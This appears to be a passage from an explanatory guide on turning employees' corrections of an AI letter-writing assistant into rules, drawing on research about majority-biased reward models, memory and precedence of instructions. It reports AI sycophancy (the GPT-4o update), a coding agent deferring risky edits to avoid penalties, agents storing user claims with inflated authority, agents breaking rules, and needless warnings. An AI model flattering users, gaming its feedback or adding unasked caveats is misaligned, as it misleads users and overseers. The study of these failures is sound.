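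*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer and are used to train other models. A single model for all users was right 87.9% of the time for people with common preferences and 56.7% for people with rare ones. On a second benchmark, the figures were 78.8% and 31.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so on the second benchmark the model usually picked the answer that people with rare preferences liked less. The gap is hard to see in the overall accuracies of 83.2% and 71.7%, because people with rare preferences supplied only about 15% of the test cases, a share inferred from these accuracies.

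Giving the model information about each user doesn't necessarily solve the problem. One method that did this was right only 34.0% of the time for the minority on the first benchmark. Zhao and colleagues did better by training a separate model for each group and then a single model to reproduce all their judgements. This raised accuracy for the minority to about 75% on both benchmarks, with almost no loss for the majority. Without a remedy like this, further training can widen the gap. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes "preference collapse", in which stronger optimisation concentrates a model's output on what the majority likes.

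Training on the majority's preferences does the most harm when it removes something that a minority needs. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Training on the majority's feedback makes the assistant mention the grants less often.

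In the shop, employees might delete "Tell us if you need this letter in large print" from 95 of 100 letters because it looks like clutter. That would be one of the most consistent corrections in the log, but the customers who need large print never edit the letters, so the log doesn't include their needs. Before approving a rule that removes text, the manager should ask who the text was for and whether those people had any say in the corrections.

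### Which rule should win

When two rules conflict on a matter of taste, the narrower one should usually apply, because employees know best how they like to write. The wider rule should apply on matters of fact or safety. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes a similar exception to personalisation where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preference.

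OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives each instruction a level of authority. Developers and users cannot override platform-level rules. OpenAI calls this framework the "Chain of Command" in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The shop could use a similar order of authority.

| Rank | Instruction | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The law and the model supplier's safety rules | Never deny a customer a refund that the law guarantees | Nobody in the shop |
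| 2 | The shop's facts and binding rules | The return period; no promise of contact unless someone has arranged it | The manager |
| 3 | The request for this letter | "Make this one formal" | The employee |
| 4 | The employee's learned rules | Open with "Hi" and the first name | The employee |
| 5 | The team's learned rules of style | Keep paragraphs short | The manager |
| 6 | Defaults for all users | Close with a polite phrase | The supplier |

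A customer's stated need, such as large print, belongs at rank 2. If an employee asks the assistant to offer Dana 60 days "just this once", rank 2 overrides rank 3, and the assistant should ask for the manager's approval. Each stored rule needs a field for its rank, and only a person with the right authority should be able to raise that rank. Otherwise an employee's habit could become binding on everyone because the employee repeats it often.

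### Learning to please

People have less reason to correct a model that agrees with them. A model can therefore receive fewer corrections by agreeing more, much as Cursor's Composer reduced its penalties by putting off risky edits. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to put agreement before accuracy.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model had begun to validate doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept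 sycophancy in check, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before the release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The account is credible because it goes against the company's interest. However, OpenAI gives no figures that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

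Other evidence suggests that people do not always reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers in three sets of human comparisons. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in one set and −2.3 in another. The risk evidently depends on who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge. An organization can reduce it by keeping approval ratings out of decisions about facts.

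### Memory and deference

A model can also become more deferential without training, because of information about the user in its context. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks. They asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without each student's context, and had another model judge whether the advice found any fault with the person asking. A memory profile of the student raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Llama did become 15% more agreeable after a synthetic conversation unrelated to the student, so part of the effect may come from context length.

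Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with invented users and counted only agreement that the facts didn't justify. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised such agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, which suggests the models were responding to the match between the profile and the question.

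Models can become much more likely to adopt a user's mistaken view when a memory system shortens the conversation. For *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked models a related question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's view. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it had the whole conversation, but 41.2% when it had only the memories that Mem0 had extracted. With two other memory systems, it switched 34.3% and 18.1% of the time. On science questions, the rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. The researchers attribute the increase mainly to the extraction step, which kept the user's claim and dropped the assistant's objection.

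Agents that write their own notes have a similar problem. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who says that discarding belongings is never correct and asks for a method that keeps everything. The agent saves this as a preference. In a new conversation, the user asks for a decluttering guide for clients, and the agent's guide tells them to catalogue every item. Across 16 models and two agent frameworks, later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, and in 25.0% it left out that the claim came from the user.

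The gap between 68.1% and 35.6% probably overstates the effect of saving, because an agent that finds a claim convincing is more likely both to save it and to use it later. Comparing runs of the same task reduces the gap only slightly, from 32.5 points to 28.4. Newer models did much better overall. GPT-6 Sol relied on the claim in 15.2% of runs on one framework, compared with 70.8% for GPT-5.5. But among the newest models, the failure rate was still 2.4 times as high when the agent had saved the claim.

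A user's retraction of the claim helped much more in one study than in the other, probably because of when it came. In the tests by Bensal and colleagues, the user backed down before the memory system processed the conversation, and the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, the agent had already written its notes, and a retraction lowered failures only from 36.3% to 33.6%. Asking the agent to edit or delete the note worked better (30.3%), and telling it to treat every note as unverified worked best (27.8%). Even after two requests to edit the notes, about three quarters of the saved claims remained, so the shop should check the file instead of trusting the agent's reply.

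*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) points out that not every use of memory is sycophantic. *PersistBench* (2026) limits the problem to questions that call for a neutral, factual answer independent of the user's beliefs. The instruction "keep letters short" can safely influence any letter, but the belief "our kettles never overheat" should not influence the reply to a customer whose kettle has overheated. When a system stores a belief, it should record who holds it and any objection the model raised.

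Vague rules are also risky. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading criteria for "supportiveness", the criteria rewarded answers that validated the user's views. A small model trained on these criteria agreed inappropriately 6.0 points more often than one trained on the opposite criteria. The researchers chose this value and 19 others because they expected such an effect, so the figure doesn't show how common the problem is. Still, "acknowledge the inconvenience in the first sentence" is a safer rule than "be more supportive".

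### Requests for less honesty or safety

Suppose a shop employee keeps deleting "Please stop using the kettle until we have checked it" from letters drafted by an AI agent because the sentence alarms customers. The edits look like a preference for calmer letters, and they would pass any test of whether a correction is repeated. Another employee might delete an admission that the shop doesn't know when a refund will arrive, or tell the agent to send letters without asking first.

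The order of precedence helps only if the higher-ranking instructions exist in writing. At a minimum, the shop should have these three:

- State nothing that the policy or the order record contradicts.
- Keep safety warnings, and tell customers what the shop doesn't know if their decision depends on it.
- Never let a learned rule remove an approval step, a check or a log.

The third instruction protects the other two, because a rule that skipped approval could allow any other rule to be added. The shop shouldn't rely on the model to follow this instruction, since agents often break rules they have been given. The mail software should hold each letter until an employee presses "send", regardless of the agent's instructions.

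Some corrections that make a letter less cautious should be accepted, because models sometimes add pointless warnings, such as advising a customer to get legal advice before returning a toaster. If the reader would do the same thing with or without the deleted sentence, the deletion is a matter of style. If the reader might act differently, a manager should decide whether to accept the correction.

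### Private data and planted corrections

The record of Dana's letter shows her name and what she bought. The shop needs those details to check the correction, but they don't belong in the rule drawn from it. If the rule included them, they would appear in the instructions for other customers' letters, where the model might repeat them. Training a model on those details is even riskier, because nobody can find a name in a model's weights and delete it.

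Gradata says it removes personal information before storing a correction. This protects customers well, but a record without the order details may not show whether the draft was wrong. The shop could instead keep the full record for a limited time, restrict access to a few people, and use a redacted copy for rules and training. The example stored with the greeting rule would then read "Hi [first name],". Automatic redaction can miss details that identify someone indirectly, so whoever approves a rule should also check its example.

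Someone may also submit corrections to make the system serve their own interests or to cause harm. The danger depends on how many people a rule affects and how little review it gets. The same few safeguards also catch honest mistakes:

- **Provenance.** The record shows who made each correction and which corrections led to each rule. Gradata adds a code made with a secret key, which can reveal whether someone has altered the record later. The code can't show that the original correction was honest.
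- **Approval.** A rule that affects other people needs approval from someone who didn't make the corrections behind it. Corrections from one account should count as one person's opinion, however many there are.
- **Rollback.** The software keeps every earlier version of the rules, so the manager can undo a bad change.

Rules are much faster to roll back than weights. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it first changed the model's standing instructions, late on a Sunday, to reduce the harm. It began restoring the earlier model the next day, and the rollback took around 24 hours.

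### Corrections as reports of failure

If the model wrote "60 days" although the policy it was given specified 30, a new rule protects only this shop's customers. Other businesses that use the same model may have the same problem. If the rule works, it also hides the model's fault, because the corrections stop.

A critical correction should therefore also go to the people who can fix the cause. If a policy document is outdated, that means whoever maintains it. If the record suggests that the model ignored correct information, the report should go to the company that supplies the writing assistant, which should pass it on to the model's developer. The report should include a redacted copy of the full record, the severity of the error, and whether the wrong text reached anyone. The developer can then try to reproduce the failure with and without the shop's rules.

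Employees miss some errors, so one report may mean that several failures have occurred. The shop should search its sent letters for others as soon as it confirms the first error.

The GPT-4o case is a good reason to take individual reports seriously. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, but user feedback after the release was among the signals that led the company to withdraw the update within days. Before the release, it had given testers' unease less weight than its favourable numbers. It has since committed to blocking releases because of such observations, even when the measurements look good. A shop should likewise investigate a single well-documented critical correction, even if the shop's average edit distance is falling.

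The developer can add the failed letter to the tests for its next model and tell the shop when it believes it has fixed the fault. The shop can then generate test drafts without its own rule to check the fix.
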